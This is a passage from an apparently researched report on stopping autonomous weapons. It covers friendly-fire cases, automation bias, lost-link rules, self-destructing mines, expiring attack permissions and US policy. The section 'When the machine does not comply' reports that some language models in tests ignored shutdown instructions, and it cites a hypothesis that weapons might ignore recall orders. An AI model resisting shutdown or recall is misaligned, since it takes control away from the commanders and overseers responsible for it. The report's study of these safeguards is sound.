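A halt was still possible after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley is persuasive about blame, but the board's finding is still useful to anyone designing a halt, because the crew did not abort in time even though the control and enough evidence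 to use it were available.

### What changed afterwards

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The panel thought that largely automatic operation, with crews who trusted the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but suited this war poorly.

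The Patriot made eleven engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so a crew that believed every alarm would have been right nine times out of eleven. But the crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, and by these counts the Tornado was the only supposed anti-radiation missile that a Patriot engaged in the war. A crew that knew how rare real anti-radiation missiles were, and how many friendly jets were coming home, would have had good grounds to wait a few seconds longer.

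The panel recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft and fixing the encrypted IFF system, which had been known for years to perform poorly in exercises. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every way the IFF equipment could fail. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the two shootdowns and that crews now rehearsed such scenarios.

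Most of these remedies take effect before the critical minute. With a return corridor, for example, crew members already know where to be reluctant to fire, so they have less to work out when a symbol appears.

### How much time is there?

A defender's time budget starts when the radar detects a threat and ends when it is too late to launch. Let D be the distance at which the radar detects the incoming missile, R the distance at which the defender wants to hit it, and v its speed. Let s be the time the system needs to classify the track and launch, and f the interceptor's flight time. Then:

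time left for a human decision = (D − R)/v − s − f

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 24 km away and the crew wants to hit it 6 km out. The system takes 15 seconds to classify the missile and launch an interceptor, which then flies for 10 seconds. If the missile travels at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it reaches the 6 km mark in 60 seconds, which leaves 35 seconds for a person to decide. At three times that speed, the missile reaches the mark in 20 seconds, but launch and flight still take 25, so the crew has no time to decide. The table also includes a gun that opens fire when the missile is 2 km away.

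| Illustrative time budget | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to reaching the ship | 80 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Left for a person to decide on an interceptor | 35 seconds | none |
| From detection to the gun opening fire | 73 seconds | 24 seconds |
| From the gun opening fire to impact | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

Someone waiting for a signal can press a button in about a quarter of a second, so two seconds is enough for the physical act. Understanding what is happening takes far longer. Scharre gives two examples from outside war. The astronauts and ground controllers of Apollo 13 took 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings, although the crew had heard a bang. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to find that another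 was stuck open.

In a similar case on the night of 21 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s in the Red Sea. The ship's captain decided to fire, so the attack was not autonomous, but it is a good test of how quickly people can stop one. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which follows the Navy's investigation, reports that at 11:25 p.m. a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain, who was supervising the watch, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement.

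The Gettysburg launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The first destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. An order to stop within the first few seconds might have prevented the second launch. After five minutes, it could have helped only a third jet, which the ship had targeted but not fired on. Command by negation relies on a superior to object, and no superior did.

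The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored, and that the sailors on watch didn't know their IFF system wasn't working. According to Breaking Defense (2025), investigators also blamed the crew's excessive reliance on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", which seems to mean that sailors with doubts did not voice them forcefully enough.

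The Navy found that the IFF fault affected other ships too, and officials told The War Zone that they had spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system's deficiencies. The Navy has also started 15 training initiatives. These measures may well help, but a failing IFF system had contributed to the loss of the Tornado 21 years earlier, and a crew in the Red Sea again relied on one without knowing it had failed.

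Such accidents continue. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, and that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March. The military is still investigating the F-16 crash, and nothing it has announced so far suggests that the firing was automated.

### What a hold-fire control can do

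A hold-fire control prevents new launches. It can't recall shells already fired, and it can stop a missile in flight only if the missile has an abort mechanism and the crew uses it. It therefore works best when used before the target comes within range. In the table's slower case, a sailor supervising the gun has up to 73 seconds to notice that an apparent incoming missile is a friendly jet, but only seven seconds after the gun opens fire.

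The control also needs to let operators stop one engagement without stopping the others. Suppose a battery's screen shows three tracks that the crew is sure are missiles and one that might be a friendly aircraft. If the crew can only halt everything or nothing, it must either risk shooting down a friendly aircraft or leave three missiles unopposed. Hawley's main complaint about the Patriot's automatic mode was that it was mostly all-or-none and gave operators few chances to influence a particular engagement. A button that held fire on one track would let a crew act on a doubt without giving up its defence, and people are much more likely to press a button if a mistake would do them little harm.

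Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to stop a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the mode, but changed this in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements of ballistic missiles were too fast and complicated for a human to take part directly. When there is too little time for a person to approve a shot, requiring approval amounts to deciding not to defend against that missile. This remains the best argument for automatic fire, and a hold-fire button doesn't solve the problem.

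A commander can still choose whether the system defaults to standby or automatic mode. If the crew is inattentive, a missile may get through in standby, while the system may shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode. Standby was a sensible choice over Iraq, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. According to Hawley, it failed because "ready" sounded like a preparation but actually allowed the system to fire. The system could have required a separate order to fire, or displayed a warning that the battery was in automatic mode.

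Staying alert for a rare failure is also hard. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the invasion, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has watched a system work correctly all day is poorly placed to decide in that last minute that it has made a mistake.

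### Trust in a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. It matters even more for decision aids than for air defence, because a decision aid can only influence what a human decides. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, and some received advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

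If the same pattern holds among soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make officers worse at catching its errors. Whether it does is far from certain, because the survey participants were members of the public with no professional training in the task and no lives at stake.

An older laboratory experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who monitored the same instruments without an aid. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted other instruments that they knew were fully reliable.

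Both groups had the same instruments, so the difference came from having the aid. The accident inquiries can't isolate that effect, although the experiment tested students in a simulator rather than a Patriot crew. An army that adds a decision aid and keeps a human to catch its mistakes shouldn't assume that the human will catch as many mistakes as before.

People do sometimes overrule the machine. On 26 September 1983, Scharre writes, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve more than five, so he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had a reason to doubt the alarm that came from outside the system, whereas the crew in the Tornado case, who were partly cut off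 from their headquarters and trained to trust the symbol, had very little outside reason to doubt it.

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that a kill switch does not give operators control if they will never touch it. He wants operators to be attentive and deliberate, and suggests interfaces that make them think before approving an attack, for example by requiring them to check other sources for civilians nearby. He also says that a mindful act cannot be rushed. This is a serious problem for a gun crew with seven seconds, but much less of one for staff drawing up the next day's strike list.

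In the pipe-truck example, the allied headquarters has eleven doubtful launchers on Friday's strike list. If analysts recheck the images with the program's labels still on them, many will probably see launchers because of the labels. The headquarters could remove the labels, mix in pictures of ordinary trucks, and ask analysts to identify every vehicle from scratch. That might take an hour, and there is usually time for that when strikes are planned from a list.

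### Shooting down a Reaper

Sometimes operators know that something is wrong, but the aircraft no longer responds. On 13 September 2009, operators lost control of an armed American MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone flown remotely, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* adds that it was heading towards Tajikistan and that repeated attempts to regain control had failed.

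The Air Force sent an F-15E fighter, which hit the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile. At the last minute, the controllers regained contact and steered the drone into a remote mountainside. The Air Force received no reports of civilian injuries. A spokesman quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* said the order to fire came only after every option for regaining control had run out.

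Outside force worked because conditions were favorable in almost every way. The pilot had to stop only one drone, which was big enough to find, slow enough to catch, and flying over empty country, and there was time to intercept it before it did any harm. The Air Force feared the drone would cross a border, but it wasn't an autonomous weapon and there was no reason to think it would start picking targets on its own.

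Shooting down a hundred small drones would be much harder. Even if each fighter carried eight missiles and never missed, it would take thirteen fighters. Small drones are harder to see on radar, and if they are searching for targets near friendly troops or a town, falling drones and stray missiles could kill people. The fighters would also have to arrive before the drones attacked, and the pipe-truck drones may be minutes from their targets. Fighters could plausibly shoot down one or two drones that have lost link as a last resort, but to stop the whole force, the commander needs a way to halt the drones without intercepting each one.

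### When the machine does not comply

In tests, some language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have not followed instructions to shut down. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) warn that autonomous weapons might also resist shutdown. They imagine a weapon told to "defend at all costs" that ignores a recall order because it conflicts with the mission. They report no tests of weapons, so their warning is a hypothesis.

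Most autonomous weapons do not run on language models. The Patriot follows engagement rules adapted from Safeguard, and a recognition program like version 4.2 labels images. Neither has a plan that a stop order could interrupt. When such a weapon fails to stop, the cause is more likely to be a jammed link, a wrong setting or a crew that saw no reason to intervene.

The test results matter more if an armed force lets a language model direct its drones. The model could then receive an order to stop as one more instruction to interpret alongside its mission. Designers can avoid relying on the model to comply by sending the order to a separate, simpler device that blocks the weapon's release, so that the model might still propose attacks but could not carry them out.

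## How can a weapon stop itself when no order reaches it?

Two of the twelve drones in the pipe-truck example have lost link. No order can reach them, so designing them to obey orders, however carefully, doesn't help. Only something already on board can stop them, so someone had to plan for it before launch.

### Limits on time, place, target and number

Before launch, a commander can limit how long and where an autonomous weapon may attack, what kinds of target it may attack, and how many attacks it may make. Suppose the brigade limited each drone to attacking rocket launchers in one valley for two hours, and gave it munitions for several attacks.

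The limit on targets doesn't protect the farmers, because the drone relies on version 4.2 to apply it, and version 4.2 labels pipe trucks as launchers. Any limit that depends on what the weapon recognises can't protect people when the weapon misidentifies a target.

A limit on where a drone may attack works only if the drone can determine its position. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the drone has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the estimate gets worse with time. Suppose the error can grow by 100 metres a minute and the valley is three kilometres wide. After fifteen minutes, even a drone whose estimate puts it in the exact middle of the valley may be outside it. The software should therefore shrink the permitted area as the uncertainty grows, and stop all attacks when no permitted area is left.

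Limits on time and number are cruder but much harder to defeat, since they need only a clock and a counter. Suppose, as before, that each drone wrongly attacks one truck an hour on average. Over two hours, the two silent drones would make about four wrong attacks. With ten minutes left, they would make a third of one on average. If each drone may attack only once, they can't make more than two, however long they fly. But a drone that has used its one attack on a pipe truck can't attack the real launcher behind the next hill.

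All four limits depend on what the commander knew at launch. If a ceasefire begins at noon, a drone that took off at 11:30 with permission to operate for two hours can, without malfunctioning, keep destroying genuine launchers in the right valley until 1:30. A shorter time limit would have helped, but nobody in the brigade knew at 11:30 that they would want one.

### When the link goes silent

A lost-link rule is a preset instruction for what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. The operator's station sends a routine signal every second or so, and if none arrives for a set time, the drone follows the instruction. It might circle, climb to regain the signal, fly home or land. The instruction might also be to continue the mission, so having a lost-link rule does not guarantee that the drone will stop.

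The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed, the weapon was not to select any target that an authorised operator hadn't already chosen. This is easy to apply when a person always chooses the targets. An autonomous weapon finds its own, so its rule for lost communications has to specify whether it may keep doing so, and for how long.

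A rule that halts a drone when it loses contact has to allow for short gaps. A drone behind a hill may receive no signal for thirty seconds, and a brigade whose drones abandoned their missions each time would soon switch the rule off. A more tolerable version restricts the drone in steps. After two minutes without a signal, the drone begins no new attacks but keeps searching, and after ten minutes it flies home.

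A less obvious weakness of a lost-link rule is that it triggers only when the signal stops. If a relay aircraft keeps sending the routine signal after shellfire has destroyed the headquarters, the rule won't trigger, even though nobody there can command the drones. An enemy could also try to imitate the signal to keep the drones flying, perhaps towards the wrong side's troops. To avoid these problems, the drones have to require fresh authority from someone entitled to give it.

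### Mines that have to stop themselves

Long before computers, navies used weapons that waited for a target while out of contact with everyone. Both sides laid contact mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and some drifted into shipping lanes and sank neutral vessels, in some cases after the war had ended. The Hague peace conference of 1907 responded with Convention VIII. Article 1, as reproduced by the U.S. Department of State, bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them.

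The hour started when control of the mine ended, not when the mine entered the water. A ship could stay beside its drifting mines all day, but they had to become harmless within an hour of its leaving. For weapons that a timer didn't suit, the same article used events as triggers. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose from their moorings, and torpedoes once they had missed.

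Hague Convention VIII is weak evidence that such rules work in war. The legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has not been strictly applicable in any war since 1907. One reason is that it was binding only if every country fighting in the war had joined. It also covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which are set off by a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. The study does find that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their accepted practice.

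The later rules for land mines are far more exact. *Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 addition to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, covers three ways for a munition to stop itself:

- Self-destruction destroys the munition, usually by blowing it up.
- Self-neutralisation makes the munition inoperable but leaves it in one piece, for example by moving its fuse back to a safe position.
- Self-deactivation makes the munition inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good.

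Drafts in the UN expert talks on autonomous weapons use the same three terms.

The most important difference for safety is that self-destruction and self-neutralisation can fail and leave a mine live, while self-deactivation needs almost nothing to work. The first two need a timer to run and then a charge or a motor to act. Self-deactivation happens when the battery runs down, which it will do however well it was designed. But a deactivated mine still contains its explosive and looks just like a live one, so deminers have to treat it as live. Self-destruction removes that problem but causes an explosion, which is tolerable in an empty field but not above a town.

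Under the protocol's technical annex, manufacturers must build the mines so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. A backup self-deactivation feature must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days. If 100 of 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the most the first limit allows, the backup has to disable 99 of them.

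The protocol sets these numerical limits only for anti-personnel mines, including hand-laid ones outside marked areas. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), says that mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missiles must have self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. Under the protocol, however, remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", with no figures. A 2006 negotiating paper in UNODA's document library lists the "active life" of such mines among the most controversial issues in talks on tightening the rules.

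Mines that a land-based system throws less than 500 metres don't count as "remotely delivered", as long as their users follow the protocol's other rules. States could postpone compliance for older stocks by up to nine years after the protocol took effect. Belarus made a declaration under that provision in 2004, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank.

Good evidence on how self-destructing mines perform in the field is scarce. American forces scattered roughly 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon's test results implied that about one in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, or about a dozen in all. In 2002, the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, noted that a contractor clearing just one sector of Kuwait had reported well over a thousand failed mines.

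The contractor's count can't give a failure rate because it cleared only part of the area, and many of the mines it found may have had dead batteries. Even 2,000 failures would be under 2% of the mines, well within the protocol's 10% limit. The protocol's limits also apply only to "activated" mines, so a mine that lands badly and never arms itself doesn't count as a failure, though someone still has to pick it up. The Kuwait figures do show that results on a test range can be far better than on a battlefield.

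Applying the protocol's numbers to drones would be a mistake. A drone that fails to stop keeps searching for something to attack, while a live mine stays where it is and people can fence it off. Mines also tend to fail one at a time, because of faults such as a bad battery or a cracked timer. A thousand drones with the same software are more likely to stop all together or not at all, so "one in 1,000" could mean a small chance that all 1,000 keep operating.

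### Permissions that expire

A fixed time limit has to cover the whole mission, which may last for hours. An expiring permission can be much shorter because the commander keeps renewing it. If renewals stop arriving, for whatever reason, the weapon loses its authority to attack.

This idea has a well-known counterpart in computing, the "lease", which Cary Gray and David Cheriton of Stanford University described in 1989 for computers that share files. When a machine keeps its own copy of a file, the central server has to notify it and wait for a reply before changing the original. If the machine has crashed or lost its connection, that reply may never come. A lease lets the machine rely on its copy only for a short term, such as ten seconds, unless it renews the lease. If the machine doesn't reply, the server can wait for the lease to run out and then change the file.

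A headquarters can do the same with silent drones. In the earlier example, a general repeated a stop order to 100 drones, but about 24 hadn't replied, and three of those were still hunting. With expiring permissions, the general stops sending renewals and waits for the term to pass. After that, none of the drones has authority to attack, and the general knows this without any replies. The Cold War bombers that turned back unless they received an order to continue worked the same way, except that they needed only one renewal.

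A shorter permission stops a cut-off drone sooner, but it also makes a drone more likely to stop when headquarters wants it to continue. Suppose headquarters tries to renew the permission every two minutes, and each try has an independent 50% chance of reaching a given drone. A ten-minute permission allows five tries before it lapses, if a renewal that arrives at the last moment still counts. The chance that all five fail is 0.5^5, or 3.1%. A four-minute permission allows only two tries, which both fail 25% of the time. But a drone that is cut off then stays dangerous for at most four minutes after its last renewal, instead of ten.

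The 3.1% is the chance of a wrong lapse after any one renewal, and a drone on a long flight faces that risk after each one. In two hours the headquarters tries to renew 60 times, and the chance that five tries in a row fail at some point is about 62%.

| Length of permission | Tries before it lapses | Chance of a wrong lapse after one renewal | Chance of at least one wrong lapse in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
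| 4 minutes | 2 | 25% | almost certain |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Twenty minutes looks much better than ten here. If a faulty drone makes one wrong attack an hour, the extra ten minutes would add, on average, about a sixth of a wrong attack for each faulty drone that is cut off. A commander who needs the drones all afternoon might well accept that, but one who expects a ceasefire at any moment might not.

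Trying to renew the permission more often may avoid the choice. With a ten-minute permission and a try every thirty seconds, the chance that the permission lapses wrongly in two hours falls to about one in 10,000. But that result assumes that the tries fail independently, and a hill that blocks the signal for ten minutes makes all twenty fail. So the permission has to last longer than the ordinary gaps in contact, which the brigade can measure on its own flights.

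Letting a drone regain its permission when contact returns also reduces the harm done if that permission lapses by mistake. But commanders need to decide who may restore permission after possible interference.

The attacks may not end at the exact moment the permission does. A drone may release a munition one second before its authority lapses, and its clock may run slow. The latest possible impact is therefore:

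time of last renewal + length of permission + clock error + flight time of the munition

Suppose the last renewal goes out at noon and the permission lasts ten minutes. If the drone's clock may be five seconds slow and its munition flies for 90 seconds, the last explosion could come at 12:11:35. The designers can remove the 90 seconds by forbidding the drone to release a munition that would hit after the permission ends. If the drone is itself the munition and dives onto its target, the same rule keeps it from starting a dive it can't finish before the permission ends.

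Ordinary clock drift hardly matters, because even a poor quartz clock loses less than a tenth of a second in ten minutes. Relying on an outside time source is more dangerous. If a permission runs "until 12:10" and the drone gets the time from satellite navigation, an enemy who can fake the signal can end the permission early or extend it. The drone can avoid this by counting seconds from the arrival of each renewal, but then a renewal that spends three minutes in a relay's queue gives it three minutes more than the headquarters intended. The headquarters therefore has to add the longest likely delay to its waiting time, and the drone has to reject any renewal older than the last one it accepted.

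Gray and Cheriton observed that a slow clock is more dangerous than a fast one on a machine that holds a lease. A machine with a slow clock keeps using the lease after it has expired on the server, which can do real damage, while a machine with a fast clock only asks for renewal too soon. In a weapon, a slow clock causes a missed stop and a fast clock causes a false stop, so designers who fear missed stops more should make the weapon's clock run slightly fast.

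Expiring permissions also help with the sixty drones in the depots, because the headquarters can ground version 4.2 without finding every copy. A stored drone has no current permission, so it can't attack until it gets a renewal. If each drone must report its software version to get one, the headquarters can refuse every drone that reports version 4.2. This also keeps drones that aren't on any list from attacking, unless a unit has bypassed the check.

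### Would jamming disarm the weapon?

Armies want autonomous weapons largely because radio links fail in war. The Congressional Research Service notes the belief that such weapons could operate where communications are degraded or denied, and where traditional systems might not. If a drone needs new permission every ten minutes, an enemy with a good jammer can disarm it by blocking the signal. The drone would then lose its main advantage over a remotely controlled one.

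American policy seems to support this objection. The White House's June order requires the government to ensure that no adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on for their missions, or prevent its use. On a strict reading, a weapon that stops when jammed violates this requirement, because an enemy can disable it by jamming it. But the same sentence makes an exception for what happens with the government's knowledge and approval, which might cover a lapse that the Pentagon itself designed and tested. The order also requires systems to be controllable, so it can hardly mean that a weapon must never stop.

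The best reply is that the first permission can cover the whole attack. If the drones need fifteen minutes to reach the valley and twenty-five to search it, the commander can give them permission for forty minutes at launch. Jamming in the valley then doesn't affect their authority to attack. Only drones that search for longer need a renewal, and the longer a drone searches, the more likely it is that something has changed since launch.

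A renewal is also much harder to jam than a video feed, because it contains so little information. Suppose headquarters sends a signed renewal of 1,000 bits over ten seconds. That is 100 bits a second, compared with perhaps two million for video. With the same transmitter, each bit of the renewal gets 20,000 times as much energy, so a jammer needs about 20,000 times as much power to block it. At the same power, the jammer would have to be about 140 times closer, because radio power in open air falls with the square of distance. A jammer that can break the video link from 14 kilometres away would have to come within about 100 metres to block the renewal. The advantage is smaller over real terrain, and a hill blocks a slow message as well as a fast one. Still, an army that uses its video losses to estimate how often it would lose renewals will greatly overestimate the number.

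A weapon's permission to attack can expire while its other functions continue. A jammed drone that may no longer strike can keep taking photographs and report once it leaves the jammed area. A gun that defends troops against incoming missiles needs different expiry rules, because stopping it by mistake could kill the people it protects. Its crew is usually beside it and can renew its permission by cable.

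Some adversaries may want a weapon to keep attacking after it loses contact. The Arizona senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth, in a letter about planned changes to the directive on autonomous weapons, that an accident with such a weapon could lead an ally to restrict American bases or flights. This gives an adversary a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded system into hitting friendly troops or civilians, and a drone that keeps attacking without contact gives the adversary more time to do so.

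None of this fully answers the objection when the enemy can jam a wide area for hours and the targets lie deep inside it. The commander can lengthen the permission to match, but once it lasts as long as the fuel, it no longer limits the weapon. An army in that position has to decide whether to send weapons that it can't call back for, say, two hours. With expiring permissions, someone at least has to make that decision when setting the time limit.

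### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that defines autonomous weapons for American forces, requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area, and within other constraints, consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". If the link is down, the weapon can't get that input, so a drone that can't finish within its time limit or permitted area should end the engagement.

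The rule sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a drone to search half a province for six hours complies with it. It covers only engagements that overrun their limits, so it doesn't apply when a drone wrongly attacks a pipe truck within the intended area and time. The directive also calls for testing, training and doctrine that together give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave this way, rather than a guarantee.

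Testing is therefore important, but it may become less thorough. Under the directive, the Pentagon's operational test office sets standards for realistic trials and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. According to Liang, this year's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Hegseth's plan to retrain AI models every night would also make testing harder, because the version in use may not be the one testers approved. Designers could ease this problem by putting the clock, the boundary and the attack counter in a small separate program that retraining doesn't change, so testers would have to check that program thoroughly only once.

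The directive also excludes mines by name, along with unguided munitions and unarmed drones. Mines have the longest history of legal limits on how long a weapon can stay active, yet they fall outside the American rule for autonomous weapons. A drone that lands beside a road and waits for a tank would be hard to classify, because *Amended Protocol II* defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground and set off by the presence of a person or vehicle. The directive would not apply to the drone if it counted as a mine, and the protocol might not apply if it counted as an autonomous weapon.

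The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon had published no update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. A secret revision may exist, since the Pentagon didn't announce its new targeting doctrine either. But the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.

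Ninety days was a tight deadline. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the 2023 version was the first major update since 2012. The White House wants the new version reviewed every year. It has asked for a directive that ensures "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but its order contains no instruction to keep, drop or tighten the rule on time and area.

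Much of the public argument has been about definitions. CSIS wants the directive to treat targeting software as part of the weapon, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. For halting a weapon, the time-and-area rule matters more than either proposal. In his letter, Gallego wrote that existing procedures ensure that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and "allow for termination", and he asked what would replace any safeguards the update removed.

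Congress may settle part of this. Besides requiring a means of termination, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into law, so a later defence secretary couldn't remove it by revising the directive. The bill would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and it would set up a central collection of failures and near misses. That collection could provide field figures on how often weapons stop when they should, which are missing for mines.

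### Writing the decision down in advance

Someone has to choose these limits, and a commander who picks them from a menu five minutes before launch may not understand what they will do. To address this, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" in a book chapter on meaningful human command. The directive is a record, made before deployment, of what an autonomous system may do when no person will be able to decide in time.

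Devitt takes the idea from advance care directives in medicine, in which a patient who can still think clearly sets out what doctors should do once the patient no longer can. In her version, the commander is the one who will be unable to decide. Some weapons act too fast for a person to follow, others do so little for days that nobody could keep paying attention, and a swarm may do too many things at once.

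The commander would have to prepare before signing. Devitt wants the people responsible to work with a system through training, trials and simulation until they know how it behaves. A simulation can slow down a missile defence that reacts in seconds so that an officer can question each decision, or speed up a week-long undersea patrol so that its few important moments follow one another. If something goes wrong later, investigators can compare what the weapon did with what the commander had authorised.

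For the twelve drones, the record might look like this:

| Question | The commander's answer before launch |
|---|---|
| How long may they attack? | 40 minutes, then only with ten-minute renewals |
| Where? | In the valley, less a margin for navigation error |
| How many times? | Once each, until an operator has looked at the result |
| What if they lose link? | They may attack until their permission lapses, then only observe on the way home |
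| What if a ceasefire begins? | Headquarters stops all renewals and announces when the last attack could happen |
| Who answers for these choices? | The brigade commander, by name |

In the ceasefire row, a commander who already has a record of the longest permission still running can tell the other side exactly when the last drone will lose its authority. Without that record, the staff would have to work out the time at noon, with the ceasefire already in force and two drones missing.

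The comparison with medicine is limited because a drone that has lost its link can't consult anyone when its instructions don't fit the situation. When a patient's directive doesn't fit what has happened, a doctor or a relative can see this and ask what the patient would have wanted. The drone's instructions must consist of conditions it can check itself, such as a time, a position or a count. It couldn't follow an instruction to stop if the targets turn out to be farmers, because it can't check that.

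Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a contract to satisfy law and ethics, and she doesn't specify what limits any particular weapon should have. The record could also protect the commander more than anyone in the valley, if officers come to treat a signed form as proof that they took care. One safeguard would be to make every directive expire along with the permissions it sets out. The brigade commander would then have to read it again before the next launch, and might have learned about the pipe trucks by then.

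## How can several commanders share the power to stop?

A depot mechanic, an allied analyst or the commander in the next valley could hear about the burning pipe trucks an hour before the brigade commander does. If only one officer may order a halt, these people have to find and persuade that officer while the drones keep attacking. Armed forces have at least four ways of sharing this power. They let anyone stop everything, let each commander stop only their own units, require a set number of people to agree, or let each nation in a coalition refuse to take part.

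### Anyone may stop

On a firing range, anyone who sees something unsafe can call "cease fire", whatever their rank. Everybody then stops shooting until the officer in charge allows them to resume.

Military aircrew use the call "knock it off" in the same way during training. In U.S. Navy training material, any aircraft may make the call. The leader and then the wingman repeat it before the caller explains why. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a manual of training rules, requires every aircraft to stop manoeuvring, move to a safe altitude and answer by call sign. In a large exercise, only the leader of each flight answers on the main frequency, and the other members answer on the flight's own frequency. If sixty aircraft fly in flights of four, the main frequency carries fifteen replies instead of sixty.

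The Air Force also has a narrower call, "terminate", which ends one local fight while the rest of the exercise continues. Patriot crews in automatic mode had almost nothing like it.

These rules make it easy to speak up. The caller gives the reason last, so nobody has to persuade the others before the aircraft separate. The Air Force's list of reasons also includes losing track of what is going on, so a confused pilot doesn't have to work out whether the danger is real. Under such a rule, a mechanic who had heard a rumour about farm trucks could halt version 4.2 and let others check the rumour afterwards.

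A false stop in training wastes some fuel and a few minutes, but in combat it can leave people undefended. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025) is only advisory for deployed units in combat operations. An enemy could also call a false stop. The Air Force manual forbids anyone imitating radio traffic in an exercise from faking the words "knock it off", but a real enemy would ignore that rule. In war, the caller therefore needs a code or a digital signature, so the power to call a stop is limited to people who have one.

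### Each commander stops their own units

Air defence has a graded version of the halt called weapons control status. A commander sets one of three levels, which Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* defines roughly as follows:

- Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile.
- Under "weapons hold", they may fire only when under attack or on a formal order.

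A commander who is worried about hitting friendly aircraft can move from "weapons free" to "weapons tight" without giving up the defence, and then to "weapons hold" if the worry grows.

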